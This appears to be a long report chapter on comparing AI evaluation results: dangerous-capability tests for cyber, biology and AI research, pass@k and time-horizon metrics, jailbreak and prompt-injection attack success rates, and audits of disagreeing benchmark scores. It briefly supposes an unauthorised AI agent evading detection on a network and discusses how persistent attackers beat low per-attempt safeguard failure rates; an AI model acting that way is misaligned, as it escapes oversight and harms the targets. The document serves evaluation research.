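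The security company Irregular tested Astra and Sol on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long cyberattack simulations. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once and Sol solved six. Averaged over all attempts, Astra succeeded 59% of the time, 32 points more than Sol's 27%. Sol would be above a 50% threshold if the test counted simulations solved at least once, but below it if the test used the average success rate. A reader who compared Sol's 60% on the first measure with Astra's 59% on the second would conclude that Astra, the newer model, was no better, although its average success rate was more than double Sol's.

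### How three developers score their tests

The safety reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover similar dangers, but the companies use different tests and turn scores into verdicts in different ways. The table draws on OpenAI's card for Astra, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the framework behind it.

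| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| From score to verdict | Indicative thresholds on some tests, plus expert assessment | Overall judgement of risk in each area | Early-warning tests, then an overall assessment |
| Cyber | ExploitBench: progress combined over five attempts. SRE-Bench: pass@1 and pass@4. ExploitGym: success rate by tokens used, up to a cap | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Cybench, for Mythos Preview: pass@1 | Critical Capability Level for misuse |
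| Biology | Lower level: scores with and without refusals counted as correct. Higher level: results from a version without safeguards | Tests run by people and automated tests, with separate automated sets for two levels | Level shared with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks |
| AI research | Fixed resources on some tests, such as one graphics processor for five hours | CoBench, measures of research speed, the trend in AECI, and outside testing by METR | Levels for machine-learning research |

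OpenAI's cyber tests alone use several scoring rules. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code, and software checks 16 milestones for each flaw. A model gets credit for every milestone it reaches in any of five attempts, and one complete success earns full credit. If one attempt reaches milestones 1 to 8 and another reaches 1 to 6, 9 and 10, the model scores 10 out of 16, although neither attempt reached more than eight milestones. ExploitGym gives no partial credit. SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, requires the model to meet all six objectives of a challenge in a single attempt, and OpenAI reports scores for one attempt and for four.

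Testing methods also change between reports. After the Sol report, OpenAI slightly altered its ExploitBench metric and test systems, which raised scores a little. It also replaced the public grader for another test, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that the grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used. Both changes seem sensible, but scores from the old report are no longer directly comparable with those from the new one.

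In biology tests, how refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Astra refuses some questions because answering them could help with weapons. OpenAI publishes one score that marks refusals wrong and another that marks them right, as a cautious upper limit. If the first score counted every refusal as wrong, readers can also use the two scores to calculate what the score would be without the refused questions.

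| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores almost 17 points below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and 10 points above it if they count as right. OpenAI uses the higher score, so Astra passes three of the four thresholds instead of two, and the company treats the model as having High capability in biology. Using the higher score is reasonable for a safety decision because someone who gets past the refusals might receive correct answers.

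The upper-limit score is a poor choice for comparing models. Astra refuses more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so its upper-limit score rises even if it knows no more biology. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps to safety training. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions and reports 57.8% on what appears to be the same virology test. The difference between that score and the 60.2% in the table could be due to chance, but SecureBio's score is more than five points below OpenAI's upper limit. Testing a version trained without refusals avoids the problem, and OpenAI does this for its higher biology threshold.

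Small tests also make it harder to tell whether a model is below a safety threshold. Astra solved 32 of 41 real faults (78.05%) from OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High capability in AI research. The standard error is about 6.5 points, so based on this result alone, the true success rate could be several points higher.

The result of a safety test also depends on which version of the model is tested. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, users complained that it had become less capable. paddo reports that the weights were unchanged and that a safety filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A safety test of that product would partly have measured Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore states for each test whether it used Fable 5.1 or the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

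### Which comparisons survive

The most reliable comparisons in these reports are between models from the same company. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench challenges and Sol solved 68.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives similar evidence from outside the company. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, a gap of 23 percentage points that is far larger than chance would explain.

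ExploitBench and ExploitGym look like the best candidates for comparing models between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic both run them. Their ExploitGym scores are comparable only if both companies used the same version, token cap, and check for success. OpenAI used a version that keeps the model offline, and it counted a success only if a second model confirmed that the attack used the intended flaw. On ExploitBench, Astra reached 100% even at the lowest effort tested, so the test can no longer measure how far Astra is ahead of a strong rival.

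*Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic's model scored 100% on Cybench at pass@1. This case is unusual because a rival cannot overtake a perfect score by switching to pass@k. However, the result covers only 35 of the 40 challenges because Anthropic's systems could not run the other five. If the model had failed those, its score would have been 87.5%.

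Verdicts are harder to compare than scores. "Critical" in OpenAI's framework has no exact counterpart in Anthropic's, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to the company's thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 level are roughly comparable, since both describe a model that meaningfully helps a person with little expertise make a known weapon. Each company judges that its September 2026 model has reached that level but not the next one.

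Tests run by one outside body avoid most of these problems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AISI's tests. It completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

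### How many attempts should count?

As with ordinary users, pass@k suits an attacker only if they could really make k attempts and could recognise a success.

Both conditions often hold in software. An attacker with a copy of the target program can keep trying in private, and running an attack shows whether it works. Pass@1 can then badly understate the danger, because the practical limit on attempts is money. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At a 5% success rate, that is the cost of 20 attempts. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's at the same price per token. On that estimate, an attacker with a fixed budget would get about three times as many successes with Astra as with Sol, which no score at a single k would show.

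The right k is much smaller when a failed attempt can hinder or prevent later ones. On a live network, a failed attack may alert the defenders. An AI system acting without permission may lose its access after one detected attempt. If it has to avoid detection at each of many steps, the relevant measure is closer to pass^k.

In biology, the second condition is often the hardest to meet, because a beginner who asks for laboratory advice may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Suppose 5 of 100 replies are correct, and the beginner's own check accepts all 5 but also a tenth of the 95 wrong ones. Only 5 of the roughly 14.5 accepted replies, or 34%, would then be correct, even though pass@100 would be 99.4%. An expert with a laboratory could check far more reliably, which is a reason to allow more attempts in tests for thresholds that concern experts than in those that concern beginners.

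Only some parts of AI research are easy to check. An experiment to shorten a training run produces a number, so an automated researcher can try many ideas and keep the best. There is no such check on the choice of what to measure. METR (2026) saw Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended task. Making 30 such choices helps only if there is a way to identify the best one.

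Since no value of k suits every actor, testers have good reason to publish the score for every k up to the number of attempts they made. Readers can then choose the value that fits the attacker they are worried about. They can also see whether the score is still rising at the largest k, a sign that an attacker with more attempts would do better. OpenAI similarly plots ExploitGym scores by tokens used, and resistance to attack by the attacker's number of attempts.

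One drawback of relying on a curve is that measuring it at large k takes a lot of compute, because the unbiased estimate needs at least k attempts at each task. More seriously, a developer that picks its decision point after seeing the curve can pick one that lets the model pass. Fixing k or the budget before the test begins prevents this, and the developer can still publish the rest of the curve.

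### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, whose analysis of pretraining loss appeared in the previous section, expresses ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50% of the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

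METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first chooses a suitable scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each test task, checks for cheating and for insufficient token budgets, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). A steep curve brings the two horizons close together and a shallow one pulls them apart.

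| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post about METR's results. Those for Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026. GPT-5 has a longer time horizon than o3 at both the 50% and 80% levels, but a reader who compared GPT-5's 80% horizon with o3's 50% horizon would think o3 could handle tasks almost four times as long.

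The choice of level also affects how fast progress appears to be. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew two and a half times. These factors are only rough because METR added tasks to its set between the two measurements. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at the two levels.

Chance could explain much of the difference, because the newest estimates are very imprecise. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set contains few very long tasks and that METR has only guessed how long a person would take on many of them.

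A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its average success rate is predicted to be 50%, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results. GPT-5 would score about 67% on the whole set if one success were enough to count a task as solved, and about 33% if every attempt had to succeed.

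Equal steps in time can also be unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 both lie in that 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in success rates can move a horizon by many minutes. The difference between 20 and 25 minutes is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

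Other testers use the term "horizon" for results on different tasks. According to OpenAI, the UK institute measured a 50% horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol on competition mathematics when the models answered without written reasoning. Those two figures can be compared with each other, but comparing Astra's 30.9 minutes with Opus 4.6's 14 hours would be meaningless because the tasks differ.

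For safety thresholds, the most pressing problem is that models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background information and evidence from Anthropic. For the later Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. In a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Tests that are too easy for a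 model can still show that it has an ability, but they can't rule out a more dangerous one.

### Attack success rates

Safety teams also test whether people can get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that succeed under a stated counting rule, and a lower rate is better.

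In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two of these rates can be compared. They draw on measurement theory from the social sciences and on statistical inference, and use jailbreaking as their main example. They argue that published rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because some comparisons are between different quantities and others use a measure that does not capture what it is supposed to.

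The same safety test results can produce different success rates, depending on whether the report counts attempts or requests. Suppose a tester makes 20 independent attempts at each harmful request, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The success rate per attempt is 10%, but the share of requests that succeed at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one developer publishes the first figure and another publishes the second, two equally safe models will seem to differ by 78 percentage points.

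OpenAI's Astra report uses both kinds of rule. For prompt injections, it averages over single queries and reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies, the model passes only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. The two sets of scores would differ greatly even if the model resisted both kinds of attack equally well.

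The prompt-injection figures mean that the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold reduction. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%, but over 1,000 attempts it would still be 88% at the lower rate. The true chances are probably lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. Still, a success rate close to zero per attempt does not by itself mean that a persistent attacker will fail.

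The choice of requests can create a gap on its own. Imagine two equally robust models that each resist 90% of attacks, but fail on different ones. If a tester collects only the attacks that beat the first model and runs them on both, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks partly has this problem, because attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that lower scores for those models are expected. The set is useful for checking that old weaknesses are gone, but it exaggerates how much more robust Astra is in general. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied training data, which tests whether Astra merely learned to recognise its training attacks but doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

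The choice of judge also affects the measured attack success rate, most of all when successful attacks are rare. Suppose attacks succeed against one model 1% of the time and against another 0.2% of the time, and the judge wrongly counts 3% of harmless replies as harmful. The reported rates are then 4.0% and 3.2%, so the first model appears only a quarter more vulnerable than the second when it is actually five times as vulnerable.

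Judges may also define a harmful reply differently. One may count any reply that isn't a refusal, while another may count only replies that would give real help. OpenAI uses the second kind of definition for its multi-turn attacks, asking whether the reply could meaningfully facilitate harm. A model that agrees to harmful requests but gives useless answers would do badly under the first definition and well under the second. The second is more relevant to a threshold about serious harm, if the judge has enough expertise to recognise useful help.

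Finally, a rate may measure the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the additional filters that protect the released product, so its figures are not comparable with a rival's results for a filtered service.

### What government testers hold constant

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests Chinese models alongside American ones. Because one tester runs them all, its comparisons avoid many of the mismatches in company reports. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking compares seven models using one method. The model that scored highest on Cybench, at 73.5%, came second on SWE-bench Verified. A reader can take that as a difference in the models' strengths, whereas a similar reversal between two companies' tables could easily come from differences in their test protocols.

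When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also fixed the scaffold and the token budget. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), CAISI used a standard agent from the Inspect evaluation library, with a weighted limit of 500,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and one million on two other tests. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the model's results, so it could not select tests that gave a preferred answer. CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models.

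CAISI notes in its footnotes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It also notes that on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it averages over tasks, while the official score combines results differently. A developer's own figure therefore cannot replace a missing entry in CAISI's table.

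CAISI combines the benchmarks into a rating on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of d points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400). The four models in the DeepSeek comparison ranged from 749 to 1,260, a gap that implies about 19 times the odds. If the weakest model had a 20% chance of solving a task, the strongest would have about an 83% chance. The rating is useful for summarising many tests, but it includes any advantage that the common scaffold and budget gave to some of the models.

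Doolpa reports critics' comments that a more ambitious scaffold would have brought out more of V4 Pro's ability, and that private benchmarks put open-weight models at a disadvantage because their developers cannot prepare for them. The second objection is weak because private tests are meant to stop developers from preparing for particular questions. The first is stronger because Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, so a plain one may widen the gap. Rerunning V4 Pro and the American models, each with a scaffold chosen for it, would show by how much.

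An independent test can also check a developer's claim of parity. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But CAISI measured it as significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written itself and that could not have leaked into training data. This result suggests that the claimed parity does not extend to unfamiliar problems, though it does not show that Z.ai's scores were wrong, because they came from different tests.

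Based on CAISI's safeguard tests, NIST (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. But the tests cover only prompt-based attacks, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards in other ways. Comparing GLM-5.2's attack success rate with that of a model available only through a company's service would leave out this extra exposure.

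CAISI and the UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model. CAISI describes the cyber tests as preliminary. One of them is the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the newer Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged step 28.5.

Those ten attempts give Kimi K3 three different scores. It got 53% of the way through the attack on average, completed it 10% of the time, and would score 100% if one success were enough to pass. If the threshold for danger were 50%, the model would be classed as dangerous by the first and third scores and safe by the second. The third score would also rank it level with Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times in ten. The difference between one success in ten and six in ten falls just short of significance at the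 usual 95% level, so the institutes' figures for average progress are the better evidence that the US models are ahead.

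## How often published scores disagree, and how to test a suspect gap

The disputed scores in earlier sections were discovered because somebody noticed that two numbers were inconsistent. These cases prove that false gaps occur, but they cannot show how common such gaps are. To estimate that, researchers need many cases in which several organisations tested the same model on the same benchmark, and such cases are rare.

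### An audit of 101,955 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) searched published scores for disagreements. They combined the test records that Batzner and colleagues had begun to gather in a common format with descriptions of the models and benchmarks. On June 4, 2026, the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Organisations write the same name in different ways, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so software matched the names before sorting the results by model, benchmark and metric, such as accuracy or pass@1.

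| What the researchers counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark-metric combinations that lack a setting needed to rerun the test | 48,698 of 50,461 | 96.5% |
| Model-benchmark pairs that only one party reported | About 49,000 of 49,865 | 98.2% |
| Pairs from several parties with a score difference above 5% | About 65 of 900 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores on one metric from several organisations, with a difference above 5% | 94 of 181 | 51.9% |

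The standard in the first row is lenient. For ordinary tests, Reuel and colleagues looked for only two settings, the temperature and the limit on reply length. For agent tests they also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but no agent record contained the plan or the run limits. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. A setting can be missing even if the developer did not keep it secret, because a detail in a report's footnote may never have reached the collection, and some recent models have no temperature control.

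Almost no published score in the collection has a second measurement to compare it with (second row), which limits what anyone can learn about disagreement. Agent benchmarks, where the protocol can matter most, also have the largest share of results reported only by developers, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

The 51.9% does not measure the share of published scores that are wrong. The 181 groups are fewer than one in 250 of the combinations, and they are not a random sample, since organisations choose which models and benchmarks to test again. The 7.2% covers more cases but probably understates disagreement, because most of the 900 pairs seem to have no two scores on the same metric and so cannot count as disagreements.

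The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, because it flags any difference above 5% of the metric's scale, whether the test has 30 questions or 14,000. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 30 questions on AIME, the mathematics competition, and two organisations each test it once in the same way. Their scores will differ by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, more than 60% of the time. On a test with 14,000 questions, a three-point difference would almost certainly come from the protocol, but the threshold would not flag it.

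Some apparent disagreements may be between scores for different models, metrics or benchmarks. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand, the software had handled 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. In their most striking example, Hugging Face put Llama 3.2's score on MMLU-Pro at 20.9%, while another tester, Arcadia Impact, put it at 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from one billion to 90 billion parameters, so part or all of that gap may be between two different models. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. That gap is too large for chance to explain, but it could come from a difference in protocol or a labelling error.

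In November 2026, the project's website, Evaluation Cards, covered 134,652 combinations, 78% of which left out at least one setting. The definition had changed since June, so this figure doesn't show that reporting had improved. According to Evaluation Cards' *How the four signals are computed*, the site now checks eight items, skips those that don't apply to a given test, and passes an item if any one of several details is given. For example, a record that gives top-p but no temperature now passes on sampling settings, but would have failed in June.

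The site put disagreement between parties at 21% but did not give the underlying count. It also reported that when the same party had tested a model under several setups, scores differed by more than 5% in 475 of 2,761 groups, or 17%. The 17% figure comes closer to measuring the effect of the protocol, and it is based on many more groups than the June audit's 181, but it uses the same threshold, so it has the same problem with chance.

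### Do developers' own scores run high?

Epoch AI's comparison of eight published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs is much more reassuring, since none of the differences was significant. For each model, Epoch AI calculated

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

and counted a difference as significant if z was above 1.96 or below −1.96. GPT-5's developer reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives a z of 0.55. The most extreme values were 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral Large.

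A test of this size would detect only large exaggerations. The standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be off by at least 3.9 points for Grok 4, or 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1, for the difference to be statistically significant. A true difference would have to be at least 5.6 to 9.0 points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

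Seven of the eight published scores came from the models' developers, while Mistral's came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Six of the seven developer scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. A t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary, gives a p-value of about 0.02. This suggests that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher, but seven models is a small sample, and the difference is no longer significant if Mistral's score is included.

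The comparison also covers only one benchmark and the best model that Epoch AI had tested from each developer. Anthropic's was Opus 4.1, so the comparison leaves out the ten-point disagreement over the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPQA-Diamond needs no tools or scaffold, so close agreement on it is weak evidence that published scores on agent tests also agree.

Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, a study for the research programme SPAR, found a larger gap in developers' favour on a wider set of tests. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, developers' own figures averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a pair only 0.2 points apart as typical, so a minority of large mismatches seems to account for much of the average.

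Those five points are weak evidence of dishonesty. A language model matched the names and helped judge whether the two tests used the same method. The grading scheme has a tier for pairs whose methods explicitly differ. SPAR's own review found that the selection of model variants favoured reasoning models. Different effort settings could produce a five-point gap without either side misreporting its scores.

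Developers' higher scores distort rankings when a table mixes them with scores from other sources. If every developer's scores ran five points high, a table of only developers' scores would still rank the models correctly. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the rival models under one setup, and only eight included any test by a third party.

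### What agent-benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two published SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points, and could not settle which to cite after an afternoon of reading. They say this prompted their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question sets from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, cost and types of failure. The agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66.

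None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so readers cannot tell whether a score came from one cheap attempt or an expensive search. None identified the exact software environment either. Several used a label that the environment's maker can later attach to different contents, so someone following the same instructions a year later may run a different test.

Part of the gap between the two averages comes from the scoring. The paper for MBPP, a set of programming problems, received full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper received none for similar information. The older question sets also have no scaffold to describe. Without the cost and scaffold scores, the averages still differ, at 0.48 and 0.71. The more serious limits are that one auditor scored only twelve papers, and that the audit measured disclosure, so a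 poorly documented test may still have been carefully run. Because these papers introduced the benchmarks, they also do not show how well later users document their scores.

### Levels and rankings

A change of protocol that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found something close to this when questions were reworded. They had GPT-4o mini rephrase almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and tested 34 models on the original and rephrased questions. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed relatively stable.

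The models in that study had average scores on the original questions ranging from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. With a spread that wide, a ranking can look stable even if models with similar scores swap places. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Strong models stayed clearly ahead of weak ones, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved by as many as seven places, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to pass several others.

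When only a few closely matched models are compared, their order can be nearly arbitrary. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five rewordings of one prompt and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On a reading test, τ was 0.18, meaning about 41% of the pairs swapped order. Each ranking used 100 samples, so some of those swaps may be due to chance.

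Scaffolds change scores more than wording does. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, on the SWE-bench leaderboard, the scores of a model listed with more than one scaffold typically spanned 15.6 points, while repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold spanned 5.4. The second figure comes from only five cases, and the first tends to grow with the number of scaffolds, so the two cannot be compared cleanly.

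How much model rankings change between scaffolds depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The 95% intervals are wide (0.63 to 0.95 and 0.00 to 0.58) but do not overlap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no scaffold that was consistently best across seven models.

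Individual ranking reversals are harder to establish. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in 156 cases. One Qwen model was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). But the confidence intervals of models with adjacent ranks overlapped, and the differences in how scaffolds affected the models were not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

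Epoch AI found that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold, but this may also depend on the scoring rule. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When a task apparently counted as solved at 80% of full credit, weaker models varied much more between scaffolds, and the correlation between a model's strength and its variation was −0.73. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16.

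*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a new scaffold roughly preserves the order of models even when it changes their scores, because it is difficult to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one. This fits the other results if large gaps usually remain after a change of protocol and small ones often don't. But many disputed gaps are small. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is as large as many leads in launch tables. For benchmarks graded by a language model, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a median claimed improvement of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, smaller than any of its estimates of the measurement error.

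These studies mostly change the protocol for all models at once, but in a table of copied scores, the protocol may differ for only one model. Stable rankings under shared protocols therefore don't show that rankings are reliable when protocols are mixed.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated the mixed case with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The researchers could move any model in the study to first place, including the one that normally came last, by giving it its best prompt and the others their default or worst ones. This is an upper limit because it assumes one party picks every prompt. When the other models kept their default prompts, one model still rose from fifth to third.

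### Testing a suspect gap

A tester who doubts a reported gap can check it in five steps.

1. List every difference between the two protocols: the version and number of questions, the prompt, the sampling settings, the attempts and how they count, the tools, scaffold and budget, the grader, and the treatment of failed requests. Mark the settings that nobody has published.
2. If the original replies still exist, mark both models' replies with the same grader and counting rule. This needs no new runs of the models and may already close the gap.
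3. Run both models under both protocols on the same questions, and keep the result for each question.
4. Under each protocol, compare the two models question by question with a paired test.
5. Report the gap that remains under each protocol, with its confidence interval and its share of the original gap.

The following numbers are invented. Model A's developer reports 78% on a 400-question test under protocol P, and model B's developer reports 68% under protocol Q, so A seems to lead by ten points. A tester runs both models under both protocols, with one attempt per question.

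| Invented results | Protocol P | Protocol Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 312 right (78%) | 288 right (72%) |
| Model B | 300 right (75%) | 272 right (68%) |
| A's lead | 3 points | 4 points |
| Share of the reported gap that remains | 30% | 40% |

Two of the four runs repeat published tests, but they are worth the expense because the paired test requires knowing which questions each model got right, and published percentages don't show that. The repeats also check the list from the first step. If A had scored 73% under P instead of 78%, the tester would probably have missed a difference between the protocols.

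Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not help to decide which is better. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for right-or-wrong results, therefore uses only the questions on which they differ. Under P, suppose that A alone is right on 40 questions and B alone on 28. If the models were equally good, each of these 68 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

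z = (40 − 28) / √(40 + 28) = 1.46

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 7 points. Without the pairing it would run from −3 to 9. Under Q, suppose the split is 43 to 27. Then z is 1.91, and the interval runs from just below zero to 8 points.

The same test can show whether the protocol affects a model's score. Suppose A gets 44 questions right only under P and 20 right only under Q. Then z is 24/√64, or 3.0, and the p-value is about 0.003, so the six points that A gains from P are very unlikely to be chance. The tester can report that A's lead falls from ten points to three or four when the protocols match, and that neither of these smaller leads is statistically significant. A may still be slightly better, but if the models kept differing on 17% of questions, the tester would need about 1,500 questions for an 80% chance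 of detecting a true three-point lead.

Agent tests have far fewer tasks. With 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, two models that differed on 17% of them would differ on 19. A 15 to 4 split of those 19 would be significant at the usual 95% level in an exact version of the significance test, but 14 to 5 would not. The better model would therefore need a lead of 11 tasks, or almost ten points. Running each task more times helps somewhat. The tester then averages the per-task differences between the two models' success rates. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

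The share of the original gap that remains is a convenient summary only when that gap is large and both protocols give similar answers. If the reported gap is one point, ordinary noise can turn the share into 300% or −200%, so the tester should give the result in points. If model A leads by eight points under protocol P and model B leads by two under protocol Q, no single share describes the outcome. The tester should report both results and say which protocol is closer to the intended use.

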